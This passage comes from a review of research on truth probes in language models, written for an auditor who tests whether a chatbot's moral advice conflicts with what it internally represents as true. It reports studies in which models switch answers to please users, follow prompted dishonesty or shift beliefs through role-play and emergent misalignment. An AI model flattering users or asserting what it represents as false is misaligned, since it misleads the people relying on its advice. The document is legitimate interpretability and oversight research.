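| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece |
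| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked false negations above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

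The two directions account for this. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, and Bao and colleagues' selection rule picked the same layer for Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor who follows that rule could read a layer where the polarity direction still explains as much variance as the general one, so negated statements are worth testing at the chosen layer and at several later ones.

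Probe performance also depends on how many steps a claim involves. Truth became readable in early to middle layers for tasks F0 to F3, but only in late layers for arithmetic and longer counts. Even in those layers, a probe trained on F4 reached an AUROC of only 0.82 on that task, and a probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on it. The drop came as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check each one without keeping a count, which probably explains why F3 was as easy as F2. In arithmetic, probes trained on A1 did well on new A1 statements but much worse on A2 and worse again on A3. Training on A2 didn't help much, with scores on A3 still below 0.65.

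These failures may come from the models as well as from the probes. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the same questions, and a small model may not have finished counting by the time it reaches the full stop, which would leave no truth value for a probe to find. Their harder statements were also longer, and length alone could cause some of the failures. Larger models may do better. Whatever the cause, an auditor who probes a premise of this kind learns little from the reading.

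A model can probably look up "Antibiotics help people recover from colds" in one step. "Antibiotics are more likely to harm a child with a cold than to help" could require it to recall two rates and compare them, unless it has read that conclusion often enough to have stored it. The auditor can't tell from the sentence whether the model has to make the comparison. It would be safer to probe the simpler parts ("Antibiotics shorten colds", "Antibiotics cause side effects in some children") and to test the comparison by asking the model and letting it write out its reasoning.

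Poulis and colleagues also tested how instructions affect probes by comparing bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Probes trained on bare statements often did worse when the question was present. Their performance dropped sharply at some layers for F0 and F1, and by a large amount at all layers for F3 to F5. But the question helped probes transfer across subjects. Probes trained on A1 transferred well to F0–F2 without it (an average AUROC of 0.96) and reached 1.0 with it. Probes trained on A2 transferred weakly without it and reached 0.96 with most of the instructions tested.

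The effect seems to come from preparing the model to judge the statement. An irrelevant opening sentence ("Green table running bright.") changed the directions less and did not improve transfer. Removing the word "Answer" left directions close to those for bare statements, even though the question remained. In the Gemma models, instructions mostly improved a different kind of transfer, from the counting tasks to the simple facts, so the benefit may depend on the model family. An auditor should at least use the same wording around the training statements and the premises.

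### Unknown and contested claims

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe, sAwMIL, could in principle classify "Lobsters feel pain" as neither true nor false. It also tests for a truth signal in a different place than the usual design does.

Most probes read the last token. sAwMIL uses the activations of all the tokens in a statement, with a label for the statement as a whole. It begins with a linear classifier that finds which tokens best distinguish, say, true statements from the rest. It then keeps the highest-scoring tokens that also fall in the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a final classifier on those. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for "true", "false" and "neither" and convert the three scores $z_k$ into probabilities:

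$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Conformal prediction then turns the scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with one label is a confident classification, a set with several means the probe doesn't clearly separate those labels, and an empty set means the statement is unlike any of the three classes. The guarantee holds only if new statements resemble those used for calibration, so calibrating on statements about invented cities doesn't automatically guarantee the same rate for statements about lobsters.

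Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the probe on city locations, drug indications and word definitions in 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They let the two-output probes abstain by counting a statement as "neither" whenever conformal prediction didn't return exactly one label. Those probes, including the one Bürger and colleagues designed, still transferred poorly between subjects, and they often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false. Asking the models directly avoided some of these problems, but the answers were lopsided. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

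sAwMIL was more accurate and transferred better. Some of its advantage comes from having seen "neither" statements in training, because a simpler three-output probe that read only the last token also beat the two-output ones. That simpler probe transferred less well to new subjects, and it became less accurate when it had to consider every token.

The directions that sAwMIL found for "true" and "false" together spanned 1.93 effective dimensions, whereas opposite directions would span one. A model can therefore lack support for a claim without representing it as false. Moving activations along the "true" direction raised the probability of correct sentence endings more than that of random ones. The standardised effect size was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for a difference-of-means probe and 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' probe.

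The label an auditor gives to unsettled statements can also change how the probe classifies settled ones. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else in the same 16 models. They then relabelled one group of the other examples as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its classifications changed. The relabelled group was either statements about invented names, statements about fiction (such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean), or random numbers that resembled activations.

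| Subject | Changed after relabelling invented names | After relabelling fiction | After relabelling random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Drug indications | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears in stories the model was trained on, and the model represents it separately from real places. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" resembles an ordinary fact, and its activations lie close to those of real facts. Labeling such statements true therefore moves the probe's boundary so that it splits the real facts.

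Group size may have contributed to the 40.6%, since the word definitions included 3,500 statements about invented words and only 2,469 true ones. It can't be the whole explanation, because there were almost as many fictional definitions as true ones, and relabelling the fictional ones changed only 9.0%. The results also describe the probe more directly than the model, whose activations stayed the same throughout.

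A model's training data probably includes both sides of the debate over whether lobsters feel pain, in texts presented as factual. This makes "Lobsters feel pain" different from the invented names and from the fiction, which usually comes with signs that it is fiction. Dies and colleagues list disputed claims as future work. Until someone tests them, an auditor can't assume that a three-way probe would classify the lobster premise as "neither".

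An auditor could adapt the relabelling method to this premise by collecting other contested claims and training the probe three times, once without them, once with them labelled true, and once with them labelled not true. If the lobster reading changes sides between versions, it depends on the auditor's labels, and the audit should report no clear reading. If it stays on the false side in all three, that is better evidence of a conflict with the model's answer. Nobody has tested this procedure, and choosing the contested claims is difficult because experts may disagree about a claim that the model firmly accepts or rejects. The auditor should therefore favour claims to which the model gives middling probabilities when asked in separate conversations.

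### Five kinds of truth

If a probe responds to moral approval as well as truth, it may score an unkind premise too low, such as the one about visits to people with dementia, and a comforting one too high.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
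| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote roughly 1,200 statements for each kind except the ethical one, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous items. The 4,000 ethical items came from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. In the main experiments, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and averaged its activations over the tokens of the assistant's reply.

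Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the kind it was trained on, and probes trained on any of the five kinds transferred well to the other four. The transfer between facts and ethics is the most important for an audit and the hardest to interpret. The paper labels an ethical item true when people generally consider the behaviour acceptable. "I told the jury the correct information" may describe acceptable behaviour, but whether it is true depends on who is speaking. If a factual probe scores it higher than a description of lying to a jury, the probe is responding to something other than whether the event happened.

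The paper's appendix makes it less clear what the label records, because it gives a prompt in which the user describes an action and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". If the label records whether that reply is correct, good transfer means that factual probes can distinguish correct moral verdicts from incorrect ones, which is less worrying than probes scoring approved behaviour higher. Under either reading, it remains unclear whether a probe's score for a morally loaded premise reflects the facts alone.

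Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did not transfer to answers that the model had changed to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and mathematics, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. The model sometimes switched to the user's answer. They paired each of these replies with a reply to the same question and biography, but with the user giving the model's original answer. Both replies agreed with the user, but only the first went against the model's original answer. The probes scored about 0.55 at telling them apart, barely better than guessing.

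The model gave in on only 8.5% of questions overall, but a chatbot that approves of a parent's decision in order to please the parent would be doing something similar. Better factual knowledge doesn't seem to fix the failure, because the results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Difficult exam questions take more steps to judge than simple facts, which may explain part of the failure. Training for chat also played a role. Factual probes scored 0.74 on the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models before that training, and 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions under the settings used for that comparison.

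The factual probes did equally badly, at about 0.55, when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. This reversed the labels, so that false statements counted as what the user expected and true ones as lies. The probes tracked neither literal truth, which would have given a score close to 0, nor the user's expectations, which would have given a score close to 1.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together, including these two, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one kind of statement doesn't necessarily find it. However, the successful probe had seen labelled examples of each failure, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception could still escape it, which is a problem for an auditor. Joint training could also make the approval problem worse, because if the ethical labels record acceptable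 behaviour, they teach the probe to score approved behaviour as true. An auditor testing empirical premises should leave the ethical items out.

To explain why some probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare their directions, $w_A$ and $w_B$, using

$$\text{cos}_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the activations of the test statements vary together. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the directions. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so a close link with transfer is to be expected. The comparison is more useful as a warning about the ordinary cosine, which was near zero even for definitional and empirical probes that transferred almost perfectly. Poulis and colleagues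 also found ordinary cosines near zero between probes trained with and without instructions, and their transfer tests are better evidence that instructions matter.

Ying and colleagues also removed the information about one kind of truth from the activations and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked on the kind they were trained on but transferred to only some of the others. They infer that models have some very general truth directions, some that apply to only one kind of truth, and many that apply to several.

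They then steered the 8-billion-parameter model along these directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. When the model was already confident in the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 for the dataset-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one.

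These effects are small, and all the questions were factual, which favours directions learned from facts. The general direction also included information about answers changed to please users, and the direction specific to those answers lowered accuracy even more. Still, the result suggests that the direction that detects truth across the widest range of claims may not be one the model uses when it answers. An auditor might need a broad probe to detect whether the model represents a premise as true, and a narrower direction to test whether changing that premise changes the moral answer.

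### Separating truth from approval

A simple control would vary truth and approval independently. Each statement would describe something a person did, and the same people and deeds would appear in both the true and the false statements.

| | Approved deed | Disapproved deed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine | Harold Shipman murdered his patients |
| False | Harold Shipman developed a smallpox vaccine | Edward Jenner murdered his patients |

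Neither the name nor the deed predicts the truth value by itself, so a probe has to respond to the combination. The auditor would write many such sets of four and average the probe readings in each cell. With $T$ and $F$ for true and false, and $A$ and $D$ for approved and disapproved,

$$\text{truth effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(r_{TA} - r_{FA}) + (r_{TD} - r_{FD})]$$

$$\text{approval effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(r_{TA} - r_{TD}) + (r_{FA} - r_{FD})]$$

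Suppose a probe's readings for true statements average 1.1 for approved deeds and 0.7 for disapproved ones, and its readings for false statements average 0.4 and 0. The truth effect is 0.7 and the approval effect is 0.4. The probe would do well on an accuracy test, since both true averages are above the threshold of 0.5 and both false averages are below it. But among premises that the model represents as true, those about disapproved deeds would have readings much closer to the threshold than those about approved deeds. The auditor could reduce the approval effect by training the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, then measure what remains on new people and deeds.

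There are reasons to think this proposed control is needed. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of goodness. Its tests include asking models to rate the same sentences from −10 to 10 for morality and for grammar. A model that conflates moral goodness with good grammar could plausibly conflate moral goodness with truth as well. The moral directions in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* can't settle whether this happens, because they separate moral from neutral text. A probe of that kind would detect moral significance in both Jenner's vaccine and Shipman's murders, without distinguishing approval from disapproval. Adding a row of neutral deeds to the control would show whether moral significance alone changes a truth reading.

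Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, studied moral loading with Contrast-Consistent Search, the probe that learns without labels. They wrote pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Some pairs made two separate claims, while others consisted of a claim and its negation. They followed each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four probe scores per pair: $s_Y$ and $s_N$ for the safe statement, and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ for the harmful one.

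Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s_Y$ should be close to $h_N$, and $s_N$ close to $h_Y$. Their polar consistency score measures departures from this, and lower positive values are better:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(s_Y - h_N)^2 + (s_N - h_Y)^2]\cdot \text{sign}(s_Y - h_Y)\cdot \text{sign}(h_N - s_N)$$

The score becomes negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. Because it is also 0 when all four scores are 0.5, they add a contradiction index, which rises when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

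$$CI = s_Y h_Y + s_N h_N$$

If the safe statement scores 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one scores 0.14 and 0.86, then PC is 0.004 and CI is about 0.20. If the safe statement instead scores 0.85 for "Yes" and 0.15 for "No", and the harmful one scores 0.88 and 0.12, CI rises to 0.77.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in the smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions scored better on average. To check that the probe was using the meaning of "not", they replaced the word with "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by an average of 0.27 and CI by 0.32. Switching between negated pairs and separately worded pairs changed them by only 0.03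 and 0.07, respectively.

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence about what models believe, but the pairs can't be used to distinguish belief from approval because the safe statement is usually also the true one. For example, adding "not" to "Black people are inferior" reverses both its truth and its moral acceptability. The two metrics also stay the same if the safe and harmful scores are swapped, and Contrast-Consistent Search doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". Good scores therefore show that a probe treats the two statements as opposites, but not which one the model accepts.

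Most of their pairs contrast true, approved statements with false, disapproved ones, which are two of the four cells in the two-by-two control. Moral advice often depends on the other two. For example, "Antibiotics will make her better" is false but comforting, and "Your father no longer knows who you are" may be true but painful.

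## How conversation, role-play and fine-tuning change the readings

Most of the probe studies so far used isolated statements. But people get moral advice in a conversation, after describing what happened and often saying what they think of it. A statement's activations depend on all the text before it, so a probe may give a different reading for "Antibiotics help people recover from colds" alone (the neutral context) than after the parent's question and the model's answer (the advice context).

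Suppose the probe reading for the premise that antibiotics help is 0.2 in the neutral context and 0.7 in the advice context. The conversation may have obscured the model's standing belief that antibiotics don't help without changing it. If so, the advice conflicts with that belief.

The model may instead have updated its belief during the conversation. If the parent mentions a new trial in which antibiotics shortened colds, a higher probe reading is a reasonable response to evidence. If the parent only sounds confident, the model has updated too easily, but its answer is still an honest error because it matches what the model now believes.

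The reading of 0.7 may also reflect what the model's current role would say. An actor playing a quack doctor knows which lines fit the part without believing them. A model playing a supportive friend might represent "antibiotics help" as the right thing to say while representing it as false in some other way. Whether that counts as a conflict depends on which representation the auditor takes to be the belief.

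### How earlier sentences move a reading

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how the sentences before a statement change its probe reading. One dataset consists of school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June. Each prompt gave the question, then premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", each labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and then one of the answers. In other versions, the researchers removed the premises, replaced them with unrelated ones, or scrambled them into random characters.

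They trained a logistic probe for Llama-2-7B on prompts without premises, then tested it on prompts that included them.

| Label on the premises | Average reading for answers they support | Average reading for answers they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The readings change in response to relevant information, even when the probe's training data contained none, but they also change in response to irrelevant text. On average, unrelated premises changed the reading by 0.90 times as much as relevant ones, and random characters by 1.04 times as much. These figures ignore the direction of the change, so irrelevant text may only have made the readings noisier. Training the probe on prompts with premises lowered the ratios to 0.58 and 0.52. An auditor who plans to probe statements after a conversation should therefore include conversations in the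 probe's training data.

When a prompt labels the premise "New York is in the northern hemisphere" as incorrect, a model's internal representation of that premise may follow either the label or what the model learned in training. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, and found that the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to such labels in its later layers. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false. When a model gives advice, the earlier assertions include its own answer. The reading for "antibiotics will cure the cold sooner" may therefore rise just because the answer contains that premise.

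They also changed the model's representation of a premise without changing the text. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false" along the truth direction, then read the answer along the same direction. Readings fell for answers that the premises supported and rose for answers they contradicted, by at most about 10 percentage points. How a model represents one sentence therefore partly determines how it represents a later, related one. The models are small and old and the prompts rather artificial, but in the same way, a claim in a chatbot's answer could affect how the model represents the auditor's test statement.

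### Conversations that reverse the readings

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes in a newer model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They used yes-or-no questions, presented each with both answers, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a logistic probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. Their margin score adds up the difference between the two answers over a set of questions:

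$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $q_i$ is a question, $a_i^+$ is its factual answer and $a_i^-$ is its non-factual answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

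In a warm-up test, a user told the model it was opposite day and it should reverse all its answers. Two examples followed, including a reply that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this exchange, the probe cleanly separated true from false answers to science questions it hadn't been trained on. By the end, the margin was negative, meaning the false answers scored higher than the true ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed too.

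Playing opposite day is unlikely to have changed the model's beliefs about physics. Lampinen and colleagues think the probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that its direction had to work both with and without the game.

Even this more robust probe failed in longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a chatbot discussed whether the chatbot was conscious. In another, the chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations to Gemma as though it had written the chatbot's replies. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margins for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in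 a similar way.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

Whether a language model has experiences is open to dispute, so the chakra conversation is probably the better evidence. Either way, the pattern is a problem for an audit, because an auditor who checked the probe on general facts after the conversation would think it worked, even if its readings on the topic of the advice had reversed.

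Several further tests suggest that the readings change with the role the model is playing. When two copies of a language model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. In an exchange added after the chakra conversation, the user asked for a review of it and the model criticised its earlier replies. The chakra readings then moved part of the way back towards the facts. Stories had much weaker effects. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings, and a story about a language model becoming conscious changed them less than the conversations did.

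Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. The switching during the argument is good evidence for this, since it is hard to see what new information could reverse a belief at every turn. The comparison with stories is weaker evidence, because it uses only two stories and their content differs from that of the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues also note that asking a question might itself change the model's role.

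The effect was similar but somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the result was much the same as with the replayed script. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a larger model or by using only the model's own words.

### Playing Darwin

The results look quite different in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which tested models playing historical characters. The characters were 10 real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and 5 invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, the researchers collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, which many Victorian scientists thought.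 They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what a model represents as true, the readings for Darwin's false beliefs should rise.

The researchers had the model take on characters in several ways. A system prompt described the character, or the conversation began with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies in character. Character training went further. It used first a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material (here, bad medical advice) makes a model misbehave much more widely.

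After fine-tuning, they tested the models' commitment to the false statements in two ways. They put a statement in the model's reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with shifts on the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Training | Shift in reading | Model defended the claim | Model reasoned from the claim |
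|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning got the model to identify as the character in 98.4% of its replies to questions about details such as its name and birthplace, but barely changed the readings for the character's false beliefs. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in character. If the claim was true and the character would also have believed it, the model defended it 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge.

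The shifts aren't directly comparable. The +0.05 is how far the character's false beliefs rose. The +0.124 is the gap between those beliefs and the falsehoods the character would have rejected, measured at layer 30. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the behavioural rates in that row cover 13 categories of statement. A statement such as "Hitler was a visionary leader" also mixes fact with approval, so part of the +0.28 could be a change in what the model approves of.

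At layer 56, the gap for character training was +0.201, and persona fine-tuning produced no comparable shift. This layer is probably more reliable than the earlier ones, because the researchers' original probe, trained on plain text, ranked statements in chat format well there (AUROC 0.92) but only at chance at layers 24 to 30. There is therefore fairly good evidence that character training changes the model's representations more than persona fine-tuning does, but the comparison with emergent misalignment is rough.

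Persona fine-tuning raised the average reading for the character's false beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43, so the average was about 0.38 beforehand. These beliefs are outdated but plausible, and even before fine-tuning they read well above the plain falsehoods that set the zero point. The antibiotics premise, "Antibiotics help people recover from colds", is plausible in a similar way, so a reading of 0.4 might be normal for a misconception that the model rejects. An auditor can check this by probing other well-known medical misconceptions.

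System prompts lowered the probe's raw scores for every category of statement, but least for the character's false beliefs. A change in format or role can therefore shift all the scores at once, so the auditor should calibrate the probe separately for each context, by placing statements of known truth value after the same conversation as the premise.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation could reverse a model's readings, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model could play Darwin convincingly with little change in what it represented as true. Their different methods may explain much of the difference in results.

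The conversations that reversed Gemma's readings were about the topics of the test questions, and the script had the model make the claims itself. The historical prompts described a character's identity and era, and the added questions and answers concerned the character's life, so the model didn't have to argue over several turns that the aether exists. Gemma's readings for unrelated facts barely moved either, so the studies consistently show that a model can take on a role without disturbing its readings for everything else.

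The studies also used activations from different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's "Yes" or "No", where they could represent whether that reply suits the current role. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a full statement in the user's turn, where the model doesn't have to treat the words as its own. Their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's turn, so the choice of turn probably isn't the whole explanation. A one-word reply to a question may still differ from a full statement in either turn.

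The measures also differ. A negative margin means that a probe ranks the non-factual answers above the factual ones. The calibrated shift measures how far a statement has moved on a scale set by the averages for false and true statements, so a statement could rise by 0.3 and still be on the false side.

Model family might also matter, since one study used Gemma and the other mainly Llama. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the larger Gemma models changed more than the smallest one and the Llama model was larger still. The probes' training data probably matters little, because Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals with and without the opposite-day examples.

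A direct test would have one model play Darwin through several turns of argument about the aether, then take probe readings on both a full statement and a yes-or-no answer. If only the reading at the answer word reversed, the position of the reading would explain much of the disagreement, but if both reversed, the conversation's topic would be the better explanation. Until someone runs this test, an auditor should assume that a long conversation about a premise can change its reading, especially if the model has already argued for the premise.

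### When the prompt supplies the false fact

A chatbot's instructions can contain false information too. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false facts in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, inside a tag that labelled them as facts. It then read the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activation into the words it would tend to make the model produce. It counted how many of the lens's top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken".

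The average count at the end of the tag was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The unmodified model therefore represented the false facts as false. Its answers sometimes followed them anyway, but almost always cited the prompt as the source. After the user challenged it twice, the model still asserted the false fact in only 0.6% of conversations. For this model, a false statement in the prompt seems to work more like an instruction than like new evidence.

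The researchers then fine-tuned a copy on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, putting each fact in the tag before the document that assumed it. When they gave this copy new false facts, the count at the end of the tag was 0.013, about the same as for true facts. The copy kept asserting the false facts after both challenges in 47% of conversations. The same prompt wording can therefore affect two versions of a model differently.

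The result held when a lens was fitted to each trained copy instead of the original model, with the counts for false and true facts in the tag still differing by at most 0.004. But a lack of falsity words doesn't prove that the model believes a fact. In this copy, the count barely predicted which facts the model would still assert after the challenges. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it made the model less likely in general to register false statements in its instructions.

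An auditor should know what else is in the prompt. Suppose the company running the chatbot has included an outdated leaflet recommending antibiotics for colds. An unmodified model might repeat the advice while representing the claim that antibiotics help with colds as false, whereas a model trained to rely on supplied documents might represent it as true. Without the leaflet, a probe could give the same reading for both models.

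### Probes that no longer fit the model

Fine-tuning can change the truth direction as well as the model's beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues measured the cosine between each original probe and one retrained on the fine-tuned model. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. On Llama 3.3 70B, the cosine was 0.58 after training that caused emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. After persona fine-tuning, it was 0.97 in one comparison and 0.82 in another, apparently because the comparisons used different layers.

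They therefore retrained the probe for every fine-tuned model before measuring the shifts, and recalibrated it on that model's readings for true and false statements. If the cosine is low, the auditor should check whether the old probe still works. It may still work, because Ying and colleagues found that probes with nearly unrelated directions could still transfer well. In the emergent misalignment tests, the original probe gave equal or larger shifts, so retraining didn't create that result. But after character training, only the retrained probe showed lower readings for modern truths that the character would have rejected.

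In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe works after the model it came from is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned models on invented documents, such as news articles and company reports, that described a hidden behaviour. They then used probes from the unmodified models to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

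The drop on Qwen may reflect a change in the model's beliefs rather than a fault in the old probe. After fine-tuning, the model also got worse at separating fact from fiction in its answers, and gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. If its beliefs had changed, an accurate probe should have given different readings too. Retraining the probe on undisputed facts can help distinguish the two explanations. If the new probe again separates real from fictional things, the old one probably no longer fit the model. If it still rates fictional things as real, a change in belief is more likely.

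How the researchers applied the training also mattered. When Nutter and colleagues trained the change on the base model and then added it to the chat version, Qwen's AUROC fell only to 0.75. An auditor therefore can't predict from the topic of the new training data alone how well an old probe will work. Whenever the developer updates the chatbot, the auditor should retest the probe on statements whose truth is known and retrain it if necessary.

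### Other people's beliefs

Models also represent what other people believe. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu, Zhang and Wang, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, which paired short stories with a belief whose truth depends on the point of view. For example, a father might give his daughter pills that he thinks are antibiotics, not knowing that someone has swapped them for vitamins. "The pills are antibiotics" is true from the father's point of view but false for someone who knows everything in the story. Linear probes could accurately read the belief's truth from both points of view, and steering along the directions they found improved the models' performance on questions about what characters believe.

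Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar separation for their historical characters. They trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would have accepted from ones the character would have rejected. The probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). This suggests that a model can represent what a character such as Darwin would endorse separately from what is true. However, the accepted falsehoods included real theories later abandoned by scientists, while the rejected ones included invented claims, so the probe may partly have learned to distinguish abandoned theories from inventions.

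This separation could help explain a high advice reading. If the parent has said that antibiotics would have helped, the model may represent both the parent's belief and its own. An auditor could train a second probe for what the speaker believes, using the same mix of right and wrong speakers. If that probe gives the antibiotics claim a high reading and the truth probe doesn't, the model is probably representing the parent's belief without sharing it. Nobody appears to have tested this on moral advice, and probes trained on tidy stories may not work in a real conversation.

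### What to report about context

The auditor should read the premise in both contexts, because either reading alone can mislead. The neutral reading omits any information the parent supplied. The advice reading may reflect the model's role or the wording of its answer. It is also taken after the answer, so it may not match the state that produced the answer.

| Neutral reading | Advice reading | Likely explanations |
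|---|---|---|
| False | False | The model represents the premise as false even after relying on it, which is the clearest sign of conflict |
| False | True | The model updated its belief, or the reading follows its role or its answer |
| True | True | Honest error if the premise is false, and no conflict if it is true |
| True | False | The conversation gave the model reason to doubt the premise, or disturbed the reading |

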